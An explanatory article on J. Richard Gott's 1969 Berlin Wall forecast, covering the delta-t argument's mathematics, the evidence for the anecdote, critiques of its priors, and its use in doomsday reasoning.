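# J. Richard Gott III's 1969 visit to the Berlin Wall and the origin of the delta-t argument

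## What did Gott predict at the Berlin Wall in 1969, and how do we know?

The delta-t argument is a way of estimating how much longer something will last when you know only its age. J. Richard Gott III, an astrophysicist at Princeton University, published it in the journal *Nature* in May 1993, and its best-known example is the Berlin Wall. Gott visited the Wall in the summer of 1969, when it was eight years old. He later said he had told a friend that the Wall had a 50% chance of lasting between 2 2/3 and 24 more years. East Germany opened the Wall in November 1989, about twenty years after his visit.

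Gott's forecast included a confidence level of 50%. People sometimes retell the story with the same range of years but 95% confidence. At 95%, his method gives a much wider range, from about two and a half months to 312 years. The Wall fell within both ranges, so the error is easy to miss.

### The Wall and the visitor

After the Second World War, the Allies divided Berlin into four sectors. The American, British and French sectors became West Berlin, which was surrounded by communist East Germany. Some 3.5 million East Germans left before August 1961, many by crossing into West Berlin. *‘Injustice in concrete form’*, in The Irish Times, recounts that the East Berlin authorities, on instructions from Moscow, secretly began building a wall in the early hours of 13 August 1961 to stop the flight. Fortune's *9 Essential Berlin Wall Stories From the TIME Archives* (2014) reprints *Time* magazine's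 description of that night, in which steel-helmeted troops and tanks rolled up to the sector border while trucks unloaded barbed wire, concrete posts and stone blocks. By dawn a barrier divided the city.

Nobody in 1969 could look up how long something like the Berlin Wall usually lasts. The government that had put it up overnight might take it down as quickly, or Europe might stay divided, with the Wall in place, for generations. Gott later recalled that people wondered whether the Wall was "a temporary aberration, or a permanent fixture of modern Europe".

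Gott was 22 in the summer of 1969. He had just graduated from Harvard and was about to begin further study in astrophysics at Princeton. In *A grim reckoning*, an article in the magazine *New Scientist*, Gott (1997) recalled that he was on holiday in Europe, had no special knowledge of East-West relations, and stood by the Wall wondering how long it would last. He knew the Wall's age and reasoned that the date of his visit had no connection to its history, since he had not come to see it built or knocked down.

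That thought applies the Copernican principle, the assumption that one's own position is not special. The principle is named after Nicolaus Copernicus, who argued in the 16th century that the Earth goes round the Sun, and so that humanity is not at the centre of the universe. Astronomers later applied the principle when Edwin Hubble observed about as many galaxies receding from us in one direction as in any other. They concluded that observers in every galaxy would see the same thing, rather than that our own galaxy was at the exact centre of a great explosion. Gott says the principle succeeds because intelligent observers could find themselves in many more ordinary places than special ones, so any given observer is more likely to be somewhere ordinary.

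Gott himself extended this from places to moments. If the summer of 1969 was an ordinary moment in the Wall's existence, there was a 50% chance that his visit fell in the middle half of that existence. He calculated from this that there was a 50% chance that the time the Wall had left was between one third and three times the time it had already stood.

### What a 50% forecast claims

The percentage attached to a range like this is how often the method should be right. If the reasoning is sound and someone applies it to a hundred unrelated things, each at an ordinary moment, about fifty of the 50% intervals should contain the true future duration, as should about ninety-five of the 95% intervals. Gott (2007) likewise says in *Longevity of the Human Spaceflight Program* that such estimates come true about the right percentage of the time if the hypotheses behind them are correct.

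Higher confidence costs precision, and for the Wall it costs a great deal:

| Confidence | Wall's future duration | In calendar terms |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 2/3 to 24 years | early 1972 to summer 1993 |
| 95% | about 2 1/2 months to 312 years | autumn 1969 to 2281 |

The narrow range is the more interesting forecast because it excludes outcomes that people at the time might well have expected, such as the Wall lasting into the 21st century. Gott gave it only a 50 percent chance of being right, so if the Wall had come down in 1971 or stood until 2000, the forecast would have been wrong, but the method would not have been discredited.

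### Gott's own accounts

The evidence that Gott made the forecast is his own testimony, and its details vary a little between tellings.

Gott (1993) gave the first account in a scientific paper, *Implications of the Copernican principle for our future prospects*, which used the Wall as an example alongside others such as Stonehenge and the Soviet Union. He wrote that he first saw the Wall in 1969, and after it fell he checked its fall against the 95% limits. By his later account, he had chosen a different confidence level during the visit.

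To check his prediction, Gott had to define what would count as the Wall's end. In the paper, he says the end comes when the Wall is destroyed or when no visitors remain to observe it, whichever happens first. He included the second condition because the argument treats him as a random visitor, and visits are possible only while both the Wall and potential visitors exist. If a war had emptied Berlin but left the Wall standing, the period of possible visits would still have ended. In 2007 Gott restated the definition for anything one might observe.

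Only the first condition turned out to matter, and the end of the Wall can be dated in more than one way. Gott uses November 1989. On the night of the 9th, according to the New Statesman (2019), thousands of people headed for the crossing points into West Berlin, and the guards stood aside when they saw that they could not stop them. The physical wall took longer to disappear. In HuffPost's *The Night the Wall Came Down*, a traveller who went through Berlin within weeks of that night recalls hundreds of people still hacking at large sections of it, and says the stretch through the middle of the city disappeared at the end of 1990.

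The choice makes no difference to the result. Counting to the opening gives the Wall a future duration of a little over twenty years from Gott's visit, and counting to the end of 1990 gives about twenty-one and a half. Both figures fall inside the 50% interval, and therefore inside the 95% one. (Gott dates the fall to 1989, though a few stretches survive as monuments.) The 50% forecast would have failed if the Wall had still been dividing the city in the autumn of 1993, a few months after *Nature* printed the paper.

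The 1997 article seems to be the first printed account to mention the friend. In it, Gott writes that before leaving the Wall he predicted to a friend that it would, with 50% likelihood, last more than two and two-thirds years but less than 24. He went home and "went on to other things", though he remembered the prediction and the reasoning. Then the Wall came down, "unexpectedly, but in line with my prediction", which encouraged him to set out the logic for *Nature*. He explains that the paper's numbers differ from his forecast at the Wall because, for a scientific journal, he adopted the more standard criterion that a prediction should have at least a 95% chance of being correct. That switch is the most likely source of the confusion between the two ranges, since a reader who knows the story from one place and the paper from another can easily match a range to the wrong percentage.

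His word "unexpectedly" is fair. In the BBC's *Predicting the future?*, a journalist who had given up forecasting chose 1989 as the year that best shows how pointless forecasts are.

The third account is an interview in Ferris (1999), *How to Predict Everything*, published in *The New Yorker* on 12 July 1999. Gott tells the story at more length here, and most later writers seem to know it in this form. He adds that he was seeing Europe on five dollars a day and repeats that he came upon the Wall simply because it happened to be there. He also repeats the forecast he made to a friend, with the same 50% figure and upper limit of 24 years.

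The lower limit in the magazine's text is wrong, however. Gott is quoted as telling his friend that the Wall's future duration will be between "two-thirds of a year", or eight months, and 24 years. A few lines earlier in the same interview, he gives the lower limit as one third of the past duration, and a third of eight years is 2 2/3 years, so the words "two and" are missing. The physicist Carlton Caves, a critic of the method, added them in brackets when he quoted the passage in *Predicting Future Duration from Present Age* (Caves 2000). Farnam Street's blog post *Copernican Principle* repeats the shortened figure but notes that it should be two and two-thirds.

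Later books also give the 50% confidence level. SpaceWar's *Time Travel in Einsteins Universe*, a summary of Gott's 2001 popular book, reports that he had the idea at the Wall in 1969 and predicted its fall with 50% confidence. William Poundstone gives the full range in a sentence of *The Doomsday Calculation* (2019). RetroForth's *Gott*, a programmer's worked version of the method, quotes that sentence with the year as 1967. Small slips like this are what one would expect when many people repeat one person's anecdote.

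### The missing record

Gott does not name the friend in either the 1997 article or the 1999 interview. No letter, diary entry, article or other dated record of the forecast from before November 1989 has come to light. Our knowledge of the conversation therefore rests on what Gott wrote and told an interviewer 28 and 30 years after the visit, when he knew that the Wall had fallen.

This is no reason to think Gott made the prediction up. People on holiday do not usually have their remarks witnessed and recorded, and a student who had thought of what he called a "curious way" of estimating the Wall's lifetime had no reason to expect that anyone would want proof. The accounts also agree on all the important points, including his graduation that year and his reasoning about the middle half of the Wall's life. He had little room to embellish the numbers, because the range follows by simple arithmetic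 from the Wall's age of eight years and a 50% chance.

The 50% confidence level is the only figure Gott could have misremembered in a way that made his forecast look better. The Wall stood for about 28 years, and he saw it when roughly 29% of that time had passed, just inside the middle half of its lifetime, which begins at 25%. At 40% confidence, he would have used the middle two-fifths, which begins at 30%, and the forecast would have failed. Any level above about 43% would have produced a correct forecast, and that includes most of the levels he might have picked. A level of 50% is also a natural choice for someone working in his head, but no document shows that he chose it in 1969.

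The gap in the evidence does not affect whether the delta-t argument is sound, because anyone can repeat the calculation from the Wall's age of eight years, and the answer is as good as its assumptions whether or not Gott ever spoke it aloud. The gap does matter if the Wall is to count as a successful prediction. That requires a forecast demonstrably made before the outcome, and a sceptic has to take Gott's word for the timing.

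When Gott collected tests of his formula in 2007, he did not include the Berlin Wall. He had better-documented cases by then: New York plays he had looked up on the day his *Nature* paper appeared, a forecast about the British Conservative government that three mathematicians had published in *Nature* in September 1993, and the 313 world leaders in power in May 1993.

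## How does the delta-t argument turn eight years into a forecast?

The calculation needs only the Wall's age, eight years, and the random-sampling assumption, under which an observer may treat the moment of observation as equally likely to fall at any point in a thing's lifetime. Gott applied this assumption to his holiday visit.

### Quarters of a lifetime

The Wall's lifetime, from its construction to its end, can be divided into four equal parts. If Gott's visit was equally likely to fall at any moment in that lifetime, the chance that it fell in the middle two parts is one half. Gott knew that the Wall had stood for eight years, but not how long it would last in total.

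If Gott visited at the start of the middle half of the Wall's life, the eight years it had stood were one quarter of that life. Three quarters, or 24 years, remained, for a total of 32. If he visited at the end of the middle half, the eight years were three quarters of the Wall's life, and one quarter, or 2 2/3 years, remained. Caves calculates the total in that case as 10 2/3 years. A visit between these two points leaves between 2 2/3 and 24 years, so a 50% chance of visiting in the middle half is a 50% chance that the Wall's future duration lies in that range.

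Glanz (2000), in *Point, Counterpoint and the Duration of Everything*, compares the method to guessing the thickness of a phone book from the page number of a typical name. Most names are not on the first few pages or the last few. If you find one on page 200, the book probably has more than 201 pages and fewer than 20,000.

### The general rule

The same reasoning works for any level of confidence. Let r be the fraction of the thing's life that has passed when someone observes it:

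r = t_past / (t_past + t_future)

Here t_past is the past duration and t_future is the future duration. The random-sampling assumption makes r uniform between 0 and 1, which means that the probability of r falling in any stretch equals the length of that stretch. The middle half is the stretch from 1/4 to 3/4, so with probability one half:

1/4 < t_past / (t_past + t_future) < 3/4

The philosophers Monton and Kierland give the algebra in *How to Predict Future Duration from Present Age*. Turning each fraction upside down reverses the inequalities, so the total duration is between 4/3 and 4 times the past duration. Subtracting the past duration gives the 50% interval for the future duration, which is between 1/3 and 3 times the past duration.

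The 95% confidence range leaves out 2.5%, or one fortieth, of the line at each end, so r lies between 1/40 and 39/40. The same steps then give a future duration between 1/39 and 39 times the past duration. For any confidence level f, the lower and upper limits are (1 − f)/(1 + f) and (1 + f)/(1 − f) times the past duration. At 90%, the multipliers are 1/19 and 19, which for the Wall means about five months to 152 years. At 99%, they are 1/199 and 199, or about two weeks to almost 1,600 years.

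One formula, Gott's rule, contains all of these intervals. It gives the probability that the future duration is at least Y times the past duration, where Y is any positive number. For that to happen, the total must be at least 1 + Y times the past duration, so the past can make up no more than 1/(1 + Y) of the total. Since r is uniform, the probability of this is simply 1/(1 + Y):

P(t_future ≥ Y · t_past) = 1/(1 + Y)

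For a Wall that was eight years old in 1969, the rule gives these figures:

| Y | Further years | Year reached | Probability of lasting at least that long |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/39 | about 0.2 | 1969 | 97.5% |
| 1/3 | 2.67 | 1972 | 75% |
| 1 | 8 (the median) | 1977 | 50% |
| 2.5 | 20 | 1989 | 2/7, or about 29% |
| 3 | 24 | 1993 | 25% |
| 39 | 312 | 2281 | 2.5% |

The 50% interval runs from the 1972 row to the 1993 row, and the 95% interval from the first row to the last. The median forecast was that the Wall would stand for another eight years, until 1977. It stood for another twenty. Gott's rule gave a probability of 2/7 to its lasting at least that long, so the outcome was on the long side of the forecast, though not remarkably so.

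The table gives a median but no average because the average lifetime under this rule is infinite. Very long lifetimes are improbable, but their probability doesn't fall fast enough with length to keep the average finite.

The table also gives more than one 50% forecast. Monton and Kierland note that the probability of a future duration between a and b times the past duration is 1/(a + 1) − 1/(b + 1), which is one half when a = 0 and b = 1. By the same rule and with the same 50% confidence, Gott could therefore have told his friend that the Wall would be gone within eight years, and he would have been wrong. Taking the middle half is a sensible convention because it leaves out the very short and very long lifetimes equally, but the random-sampling assumption doesn't require it.

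The intervals depend only on an object's age, not on its material or on politics. In *The Doomsday Argument*, Bostrom quotes a passage from the 1993 paper in which Gott recalls that he also first saw Stonehenge in 1969. Gott took it to be about 3,868 years old, which gives a 50% interval of about 1,290 to 11,600 more years.

### Which visitors would have been right?

Gott's 50% interval would have been correct only for visitors who arrived during the middle half of the Wall's existence. The Wall divided Berlin from 13 August 1961 to 9 November 1989, a little over 28 years, and a quarter of that is just over seven years. The middle half therefore ran from early September 1968 to mid-October 1982.

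Gott's forecast would have failed if he had visited a year earlier. In the middle of July 1968 the Wall was just over 6.9 years old, so the upper limit of the 50% interval would have been another 20.8 years. That limit ran out in April 1989, less than seven months before the Wall fell. A visit too late would have produced a forecast that was too long. On 1 January 1983 the Wall was about 21.4 years old, so the interval would have started at 7.1 more years and excluded any end before February 1990.

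At 95% confidence, nearly everybody succeeds. The only visitors to fail are those who came before late April 1962 or after late February 1989.

The 50% forecast works half the time in the sense that half the visitors would be right if their visits were spread evenly over the Wall's existence and each applied the rule. This would be true however long the Wall lasted, because half the visits would always fall in the middle half of its existence. Caves accepts this and shows that it also holds for any collection of things with different lifetimes. But he calls the result trivial and denies that it justifies a forecast once the visitor knows the Wall's age. His objection depends on the prior, meaning the probabilities one gives to possible total lifetimes before learning the age.

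Glanz reports that Gott visited the Soviet Union in 1977, when it was 55 years old, and that the 95% interval for its remaining life was 17 months to 2,145 years. It lasted another 14 years, well inside that range. But the 50% interval, the kind Gott used at the Wall, would have started at a little over 18 years, so that forecast would have failed because his visit came too late in the Soviet Union's life.

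The argument also depends on visits being spread evenly over the Wall's lifetime. Real visitors did not arrive at a constant rate, and some came because of what was happening to the Wall. Anyone in the crowd on the night of 9 November 1989 who applied the 50% interval would have given the Wall at least nine more years, even though they were there because it was opening.

### Where Gott would not use the rule

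Gott made the same distinction, using a wedding as his example. He wrote in 1997 that you can't use the formula at a wedding to forecast how long the marriage will last, because you are there to see it begin. The fraction r is close to zero by arrangement, and treating it as random gives absurd results. Two hours after the vows, the 95% interval would predict that the marriage will last between another three minutes and a little over three days.

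The argument can fairly be applied to the same marriage later on, if the date of the forecast has nothing to do with the marriage. Gott uses the example of Prince Charles and Princess Diana, who had been married for 11.8 years when his *Nature* paper came out on 27 May 1993. They divorced 3.26 years later, well within the 95% interval. That is again outside the 50% interval, which starts at a third of 11.8 years, or just over 3.9 years.

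Gott also excludes the universe itself. Intelligent observers appeared only long after the Big Bang, so a random observer's moment is not a random draw from the universe's whole lifetime. The Wall did not have this problem, because Berliners could see it from the first morning.

The remaining exclusion applies even when the moment of observation is ordinary. If there are records of how long similar things have lasted, Gott advises using them. He says that statistics on people who have died will predict your own lifetime better than the formula. He was 46.3 years old on the day his paper appeared, and the 95% interval gave him between 1.2 and 1,806 more years. He calculated from tables of ages and life expectancy that intervals like this one would be correct for 96% of people alive that day. That is close to the intended 95%, but the intervals are too wide to be useful to an insurer.

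Gott shows how much better information helps with the case of President Bill Clinton, who had been in office for 127 days on the same date. His three 95% forecasts of Clinton's remaining time in office were:

- 3 to 4,953 days, from the 127 days alone;
- 72 to 4,295 days, from the time that earlier presidents had served;
- 226 to 2,796 days, from the constitutional rules together with the records of earlier presidents.

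Clinton left after 2,795 days, so all of the forecasts were correct. Gott likens the first forecast to an X-ray telescope that places a source somewhere inside a large box on the sky. A sharper telescope may later place it in a smaller box without making the first reading wrong.

This defence works for Clinton because the better forecast falls within the range of the cruder one. In other cases the two conflict. Monton and Kierland imagine walking past a colleague's class when you know the timetable. If the class has been going for forty minutes and has ten left, Gott's rule would still give it an even chance of lasting at least another forty, which no one who knew the timetable could believe. Gott has conceded that radioactive decay and similar processes are another such case. If you know the decay rate, the age is irrelevant, since an old atom is no closer to decaying than a new one. Caves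 gives the example of an excited atom that survives for 20 minutes on average and has already lasted 15. Gott's rule gives it a 20% chance of lasting at least another hour, but the true figure is about 5%.

Caves also listed the 24 dogs owned by people in his department, picked the six older than ten, and offered to bet $1,000 on each that it would not live to twice its age. Gott's rule gave each dog a one-half chance of doubling its age, and Caves offered two-to-one odds in Gott's favour. Glanz reports that Gott declined, saying that the formula would apply to all 24 dogs but that Caves had chosen the six unfairly. Picking the oldest dogs does break the random-sampling assumption, because most of them are near the end of their lives, but recognising that ten is old for a dog requires knowing roughly how long dogs live.

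Commentators disagree about how strictly Gott keeps to these limits. Bostrom complains that Gott gives the wedding and the universe as exceptions but does not explain when the argument does apply. Caves lists things Gott has applied it to, including Christianity, General Motors and *The New York Times*, and concludes that the cautions "don't cramp his style much". Monton and Kierland read him more generously, as offering a method only for cases where one has no information about how long the thing will last. On that reading, the method applies to the Wall only if a visitor in 1969 had no such information.

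## Was the forecast justified by what Gott knew in 1969?

Gott believed that the date of his visit had nothing to do with the Wall's history, and he knew that the Wall was eight years old. Caves argues that knowing the Wall's age changes what anyone can conclude from the arbitrary timing of the visit.

### The visitor who knows the date

Caves examines the story as Gott told it to *The New Yorker* and calls the reasoning about quarters "impeccable" for a visitor who does not know when the Wall went up. But such a visitor learns only how the Wall's future duration probably compares with its past duration, and can't turn this into a number of years.

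Gott knew that construction of the Wall began in 1961. In Caves's view, that put him at a special time, eight years after construction. Caves uses a story to illustrate the difference that knowing the age makes. Terrorists lock you in a room, tell you that a timer will tick for 30 minutes before releasing poison gas, and drug you. If you wake to the ticking and can't see the dial, you can reasonably treat every point in the 30 minutes as equally likely. But if you can see that 20 minutes have passed, you know that you have ten left.

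Nobody knew the Wall's total lifetime in advance, so a visitor in 1969 had to rely on a prior. Let Q(T) be the probability, judged before learning the Wall's age, that it would last at least T years. On learning that it has stood for eight years, the visitor strikes out every shorter lifetime. The remaining lifetimes keep their relative probabilities, and the visitor divides them all by Q(8) so that they add up to 1 again. This gives:

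P(t_future ≥ Y · t_past) = Q((1 + Y) · t_past) / Q(t_past)

Suppose somebody in 1961 gave the Wall an 80% chance of reaching eight years and a 40% chance of reaching 32. On finding it still there in 1969, that person should give it a 50% chance (40/80) of standing until 1993, whereas Gott's rule gives 25%.

The formula matches Gott's rule for every Y only if Q(T) is proportional to 1/T for T of eight years or more. If Q(T) = c/T for some constant c, the formula becomes c/((1 + Y) · t_past) divided by c/t_past, which is 1/(1 + Y). Gott's rule is therefore right for somebody who thinks the Wall is half as likely to reach 32 years as 16, half as likely to reach 64 as 32, and so on with every doubling.

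Someone with those beliefs can keep using the rule as the Wall ages. In 1969 the rule gives the Wall a 1/2 chance of reaching 16 years and a 1/4 chance of reaching 32. If the Wall is still there in 1977, its chance of reaching 32 therefore rises to 1/2, which is also what the rule gives for a 16-year-old wall. Monton and Kierland use a similar check to show that Gott's rule is consistent with Bayesian updating, the standard procedure for revising probabilities given new evidence.

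### Buch's objection and Gott's reply

In 1994, *Nature* printed a letter from P. Buch that criticised Gott for leaving out the prior, along with Gott's reply. According to Caves, Buch kept Gott's assumption that every age from zero to the total lifetime is equally likely. Buch's analysis reproduces Gott's rule if the prior probability density of a total lifetime T is proportional to 1/T.

This prior gives equal weight to lifetimes of one to ten years, ten to 100 years, 100 to 1,000 years, and so on for ever. The total weight is infinite, so the prior cannot be normalised (rescaled to add up to 1), and Buch concluded that Gott's rule was unreasonable.

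Gott accepted the Bayesian analysis and defended the 1/T prior, known as the Jeffreys prior after the statistician Harold Jeffreys. He called it "the appropriate vague Bayesian prior" for someone who has no idea how long a thing will last. He replied that the prior's infinite total is not a problem, because the probabilities add up to 1 once the observer has taken the age into account. Caves thinks Gott was right about this. Monton and Kierland agree, though they note that the philosophers Howson and Urbach do not.

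Olum (2000), in *The doomsday argument and the number of possible observers*, asks what chance you would have given the Wall, when it was new, of lasting between one and 100 years. Under the vague prior the chance is zero, because the prior gives that range a finite weight out of an infinite total. Gott had suggested setting a tiny lower limit and a huge upper limit on the lifetime, and once recommended an upper limit of 10^5,000,000 years. Olum calculates that with this limit the Wall would have had a one in a million chance of lasting between one year and 100,000 years.

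Nobody in 1961 could have believed that, but Gott's forecast doesn't depend on such an extreme limit. If the longest possible lifetime is 1,000 years and the shortest is a day, the prior adds up to 1 and Buch's calculation gives the 50% interval a probability of 50.4%. With a maximum of 100 years, the figure is 54%.

### Why Caves gets 1/T² instead

Caves has a different objection, that the Buch–Gott calculation ignores how likely Gott was to find a wall at all. Suppose a visitor thinks beforehand that the Wall is equally likely to last 16 years or 32. An age of eight years is twice as probable for a 16-year wall as for a 32-year one, because the 16-year wall has half as many possible ages. On Buch's method, finding the Wall at eight years old therefore makes the odds two to one in favour of 16 years. But a traveller who arrives at a random date is twice as likely to find a 32-year wall standing.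 The two effects cancel and the odds stay even, as they do if the visitor only rules out lifetimes under eight years.

If learning the Wall's age only rules out shorter lifetimes, the prior must already have the shape of Gott's forecast, which is a density proportional to 1/T². The corresponding survival probability, Q(T), is proportional to 1/T. Buch and Gott could start from a prior density proportional to 1/T because their method introduces another factor of 1/T with the age. In *How to Select Observers*, Garisto (2020) also concludes that Gott's result needs a 1/T² prior. This prior can't be normalised either, because it puts infinite weight on very short lifetimes, but the Wall's age rules those out.

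Caves was not the first to argue that Gott ignores both the prior and the greater chance of coming across long-lasting things. Bostrom writes in *The Doomsday Argument* that he published both criticisms in 1997. Olum credits Buch's letter with both, although Caves says Buch's own analysis misses the second.

Monton and Kierland reply that Gott's prior could describe only the processes of a given kind that exist now, rather than all that ever exist. It would then already include the correction for long-lasting things. As Caves himself noted in 2008, a 1/T prior for things that exist now amounts to a 1/T² prior for all things that ever exist. Both sides can therefore reach Gott's rule. They differ over which group of things the prior should treat as having no typical lifetime. Monton and Kierland say that rationality doesn't require either choice, but they think it reasonable to choose the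 things that exist now.

They also point out that Caves's correction assumes that processes of this kind are scattered randomly through time. If they all existed only now, nobody could arrive too early or too late to see one, and the correction would be unnecessary. They admit this example is somewhat far-fetched.

Bostrom says that to use Gott's method, you must be convinced that the period in which you could have made your observation is the same as the thing's lifetime, however long that turns out to be. Gott's visit doesn't meet this condition. He was in Europe in the summer of 1969 because he had just graduated, and if East Germany had pulled the Wall down in 1965, he could still have visited Berlin that summer and found it gone.

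Garisto raises the related problem that anyone born before a long-lasting structure went up can see only the earliest part of its life. Gott was 14 when construction of the Wall began. If it had lasted 320 years, the most his 95% interval allows, he would have seen only its first 85 years even if he lived to 100. In that case, his visit could not have fallen at a random point in the Wall's life. Caves is therefore right that the Copernican principle alone doesn't justify the forecast, which also needs a suitable prior.

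### Did a tourist have any idea how long walls last?

A 1/T prior suits someone who has no idea, even roughly, how long things of this kind last. Monton and Kierland argue that Gott meant his rule only for people in that position. They cite his *Nature* paper, in which he called his forecast for humanity arguably the best available "short of having actual data" on other intelligent species.

Monton and Kierland imagine a visitor to a park full of geysers who knows nothing about how long geysers spout. Signs show that one geyser has been spouting for minutes and its neighbour for years. Most people would be more surprised to see the longer-running one stop. Monton and Kierland call this change in expectations a "Gott-like shift", and they think it is often reasonable even where Gott's exact numbers are not.

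Gott defended the vague prior mainly by arguing that it agrees with the Copernican principle. That argument is circular if the prior is supposed to support the principle. Another defense of his numbers relies on the physicist E. T. Jaynes, who proved that this prior, 1/T, is the only one that makes your predictions independent of both the date you arrive and the scale of time involved. For example, if you misread "years" as "minutes" on a geyser's sign, you correct the forecast by changing the unit and keeping the numbers.

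In 1969, Gott's rule gave the eight-year-old Wall a 75% chance of being gone within another 24 years. Applied in October 1961, when the Wall was eight weeks old, the rule would have given it the same chance of being gone within another 24 weeks. Anyone who found the 1961 forecast implausible already had some time scale in mind, even if it was only a rough sense of how long governments stick to their policies.

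Monton and Kierland share this reservation. They call Jaynes's proof "a beautiful result" but say it is "not typically applicable in practice", because people usually know enough to rule out some lifetimes, such as a geyser outlasting the Sun. Crooked Timber's *Towards a survival analysis for the Copernicans* (2007) similarly objects that the method in effect assumes you have no relevant information beyond your single observation.

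Ord (2023), in *The Lindy Effect*, gets Gott's rule without assuming a random visit or total ignorance. He considers something with a constant but unknown risk of ending. The longer it survives, the stronger the evidence that this constant risk is low. If every level of risk from zero up to some maximum is equally likely beforehand, the probability of surviving to T eventually becomes proportional to 1/T, as Gott's rule requires.

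How soon this happens depends on the maximum risk. If the maximum in Ord's formula is one per year, the Wall had about a 37% chance of falling in its first year. Once it had survived eight years, its chance of lasting another 24 was 25%, the same as under Gott's rule. If the maximum is 0.1 per year, the first-year chance of falling was only about 5%, and the chance of lasting another 24 years rises to 44%. Gott's numbers therefore suit someone who thought in 1961 that the Wall might well come down within months.

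### Adding a time scale

Caves thinks the relevant time scales are easy to identify. The people who run an institution and the support it receives change over a generation of about 30 years, or over a human lifetime. He says the same time scales apply to the physical products of institutions, including the Wall, which also face erosion.

Caves shows the effect with the journal *Nature*, which was 123 years old in 1993. Gott's rule gives it a 50% chance of publishing for another 123 years. Caves gets 13% by assuming a constant risk of closure and an average lifetime of 60 years. He gets about 30% from a compromise formula in which the risk falls with age, but more slowly than under Gott's rule.

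Caves doesn't calculate figures for the Wall, but his formulas give the following results for a wall that is eight years old:

| Assumption | Chance of lasting 2 2/3 to 24 more years | Chance of lasting more than 24 years | Median future duration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gott's rule | 50% | 25% | 8 years |
| Constant risk, 30-year scale | 47% | 45% | 21 years |
| Constant risk, 60-year scale | 29% | 67% | 42 years |
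| Falling risk, 30-year scale | 50% | 36% | 14 years |
| Falling risk, 60-year scale | 41% | 48% | 22 years |

With a 30-year scale, Gott's 50% interval keeps almost all of its probability, and the bigger change is outside it. All four alternatives give the Wall a better chance of lasting more than 24 further years than Gott's rule does, because eight years is young for something whose prospects change over a generation. *Nature* was already old by the same standard, so Gott's rule overstates its chance of a long future.

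Olum found a similar pattern in the running times of Broadway shows that opened between 1970 and 1990. The vague prior would put equal numbers of shows in each doubling of running time, but the actual numbers peak at around 50 to 100 days. Beyond the peak they fall off, which corresponds to a density of about 1/T^1.7. This is close to Caves's 1/T² and helps explain why Gott's rule works well for established shows, though the rule underestimates how long very new ones will last.

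Assuming a time scale for the Wall's survival also changes the 95% interval. Gott's rule gives the Wall a 2.5% chance of lasting more than another 312 years, the interval's upper limit. If the Wall instead faced a constant risk of falling, that chance would be about 0.6% with an average remaining life of 60 years, and about 0.003% with an average of 30 years.

These scales are rough guesses, and a tourist could reasonably have chosen others. Caves concedes that hardly anyone has studied how to build them into a prior, and he thinks current information about a particular case is usually worth more. For the Wall, that meant information about East Germany and the Soviet Union, and Gott had no special knowledge of either. For someone in his position, a 50% chance that the Wall would last between 2 2/3 and 24 more years was a reasonable guess. It was harder to justify giving it only a 25% chance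 of lasting more than 24 years.

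## How did the story become the standard example, and how much does it prove?

Gott might never have published the delta-t argument if the Wall had stood longer than he predicted. In his 1993 paper, he uses the Wall as one of several examples of a rule that he then applies to humanity.

### From the Wall to the human species

Gott took *Homo sapiens* to be about 200,000 years old, which gives the species between 5,100 and 7.8 million more years at 95% confidence. His abstract covers only this forecast and its consequences, such as the poor prospects for colonising the Galaxy. The press noticed quickly, and an item from the American Physical Society's newsletter, *The Copernican Principle* (1993), was circulating nine days after the paper came out. It joked that people can ignore an article in *Nature* but not one that reaches the science pages of *The New York Times*.

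Gott moved the story of his Berlin visit to the opening of his 1997 *New Scientist* article. He then discusses a British government and some New York shows, so readers have seen the formula succeed several times before he remarks that "this is all good fun" and turns to extinction. He also applies the formula to human spaceflight, which was 32 years old in 1993, and predicts with 95% confidence that it would last between another 10 months and another 1,248 years. He concludes that people should settle Mars soon, while they still can.

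Gott supports the forecast for humanity by comparing it with how long other species have lasted. Mammal species last two million years on average, and in 2007 Gott calculated that a typical one has between 50,000 and 7.4 million years left, at 95% confidence. The upper limit is close to the one he got from humanity's age alone, but the lower limit is about ten times higher.

Ferris's 1999 *New Yorker* article brought the story to a much larger audience, including Caves, who wrote his critique in response. Glanz then reported the dispute in *The New York Times*. Twenty years later, Poundstone built a popular book, *The Doomsday Calculation*, around the same kind of reasoning. He first thought the argument for human extinction was "completely nuts" but came to believe that Gott's version contains no error.

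Jack Murtagh, who writes about mathematics for Scientific American, uses the Wall as evidence in *Can math predict the end of humanity?*, which was online by June 2026. Murtagh starts from the roughly 117 billion people born so far and treats a person's place in the order of all human births as a random draw from everyone who will ever live. That gives a 50% chance that between 39 and 351 billion more people will be born, which would take 295 to 2,659 years at 132 million births a year. For readers who find the reasoning specious, Murtagh adds that it has "a track record of successful predictions", and cites the Wall and the New York shows.

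Those predictions used age in years, however, and for humanity, age gives a very different answer from a count of people. From an age of 200,000 years, Gott's rule gives a 50% interval of about 67,000 to 600,000 more years. Even the lower limit is 25 times Murtagh's upper limit. Poundstone's figure, a 50% chance of extinction within 760 years, also comes from counting people. The median based on humanity's age is another 200,000 years.

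The philosopher Elliott Sober, in *An Empirical Critique of Two Versions of the Doomsday Argument* (2003), points out that the two methods are incompatible unless births are spread evenly over the history of the species, which they are not, because the population has grown so much. To forecast the Wall's future in Murtagh's way, Gott would have needed to know how many people had already visited it. The Wall's fall therefore provides little evidence about forecasts from birth rank.

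Monton and Kierland note that Gott's version of the argument would cheer up anyone who sees almost no hope of intelligent life on Earth lasting more than a million years in total, since his rule gives that a 20% chance. The better-known doomsday argument, which the physicist Brandon Carter and the philosopher John Leslie developed from birth rank, can only make people more pessimistic.

### How retellings change the forecast

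Writers who retell the story often omit or change part of the forecast. In *Polycrisis*, a blog post that draws on an essay by Poundstone, Gott tells his friend, as if it were certain, that the Wall would last at least 2 2/3 more years and at most 24. The post mentions only later, when it explains the method, that the forecast had a 50% chance of being right.

Decision Science News' *Gott's Principle* gives a 95% interval of 8.42 to 160 years for the Wall's total lifetime, but the correct confidence level for those limits is 90%. They come from supposing that eight years was 95% or 5% of the Wall's life, which leaves out 5% at each end. The 95% interval is 8.2 to 320 years.

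In another version, Gott was 50% confident that the Wall would be gone by 1993. Under his rule the probability is 75%, because it includes the 25% chance that the Wall would fall before 1972. You Exec replaces the range with a single guess that the Wall would stand for another eight years. That is the median under Gott's rule, but the Wall stood twelve years longer than that.

Glanz wrote that humanity would probably last another 200,000 to 8 million years, but those are roughly Gott's limits for the species' total lifetime, including the 200,000 years already past.

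In most of these versions of the Berlin story, the Wall still falls within the predicted period, so readers have no reason to check the numbers.

### How hard a test was the Wall?

Sober accepts that the Wall's fall within the 95% interval is evidence for Gott's method, but thinks it is very weak. He compares it to testing whether a coin is fair by seeing if a hundred tosses give between 1% and 99% heads, a test that a badly bent coin will also pass.

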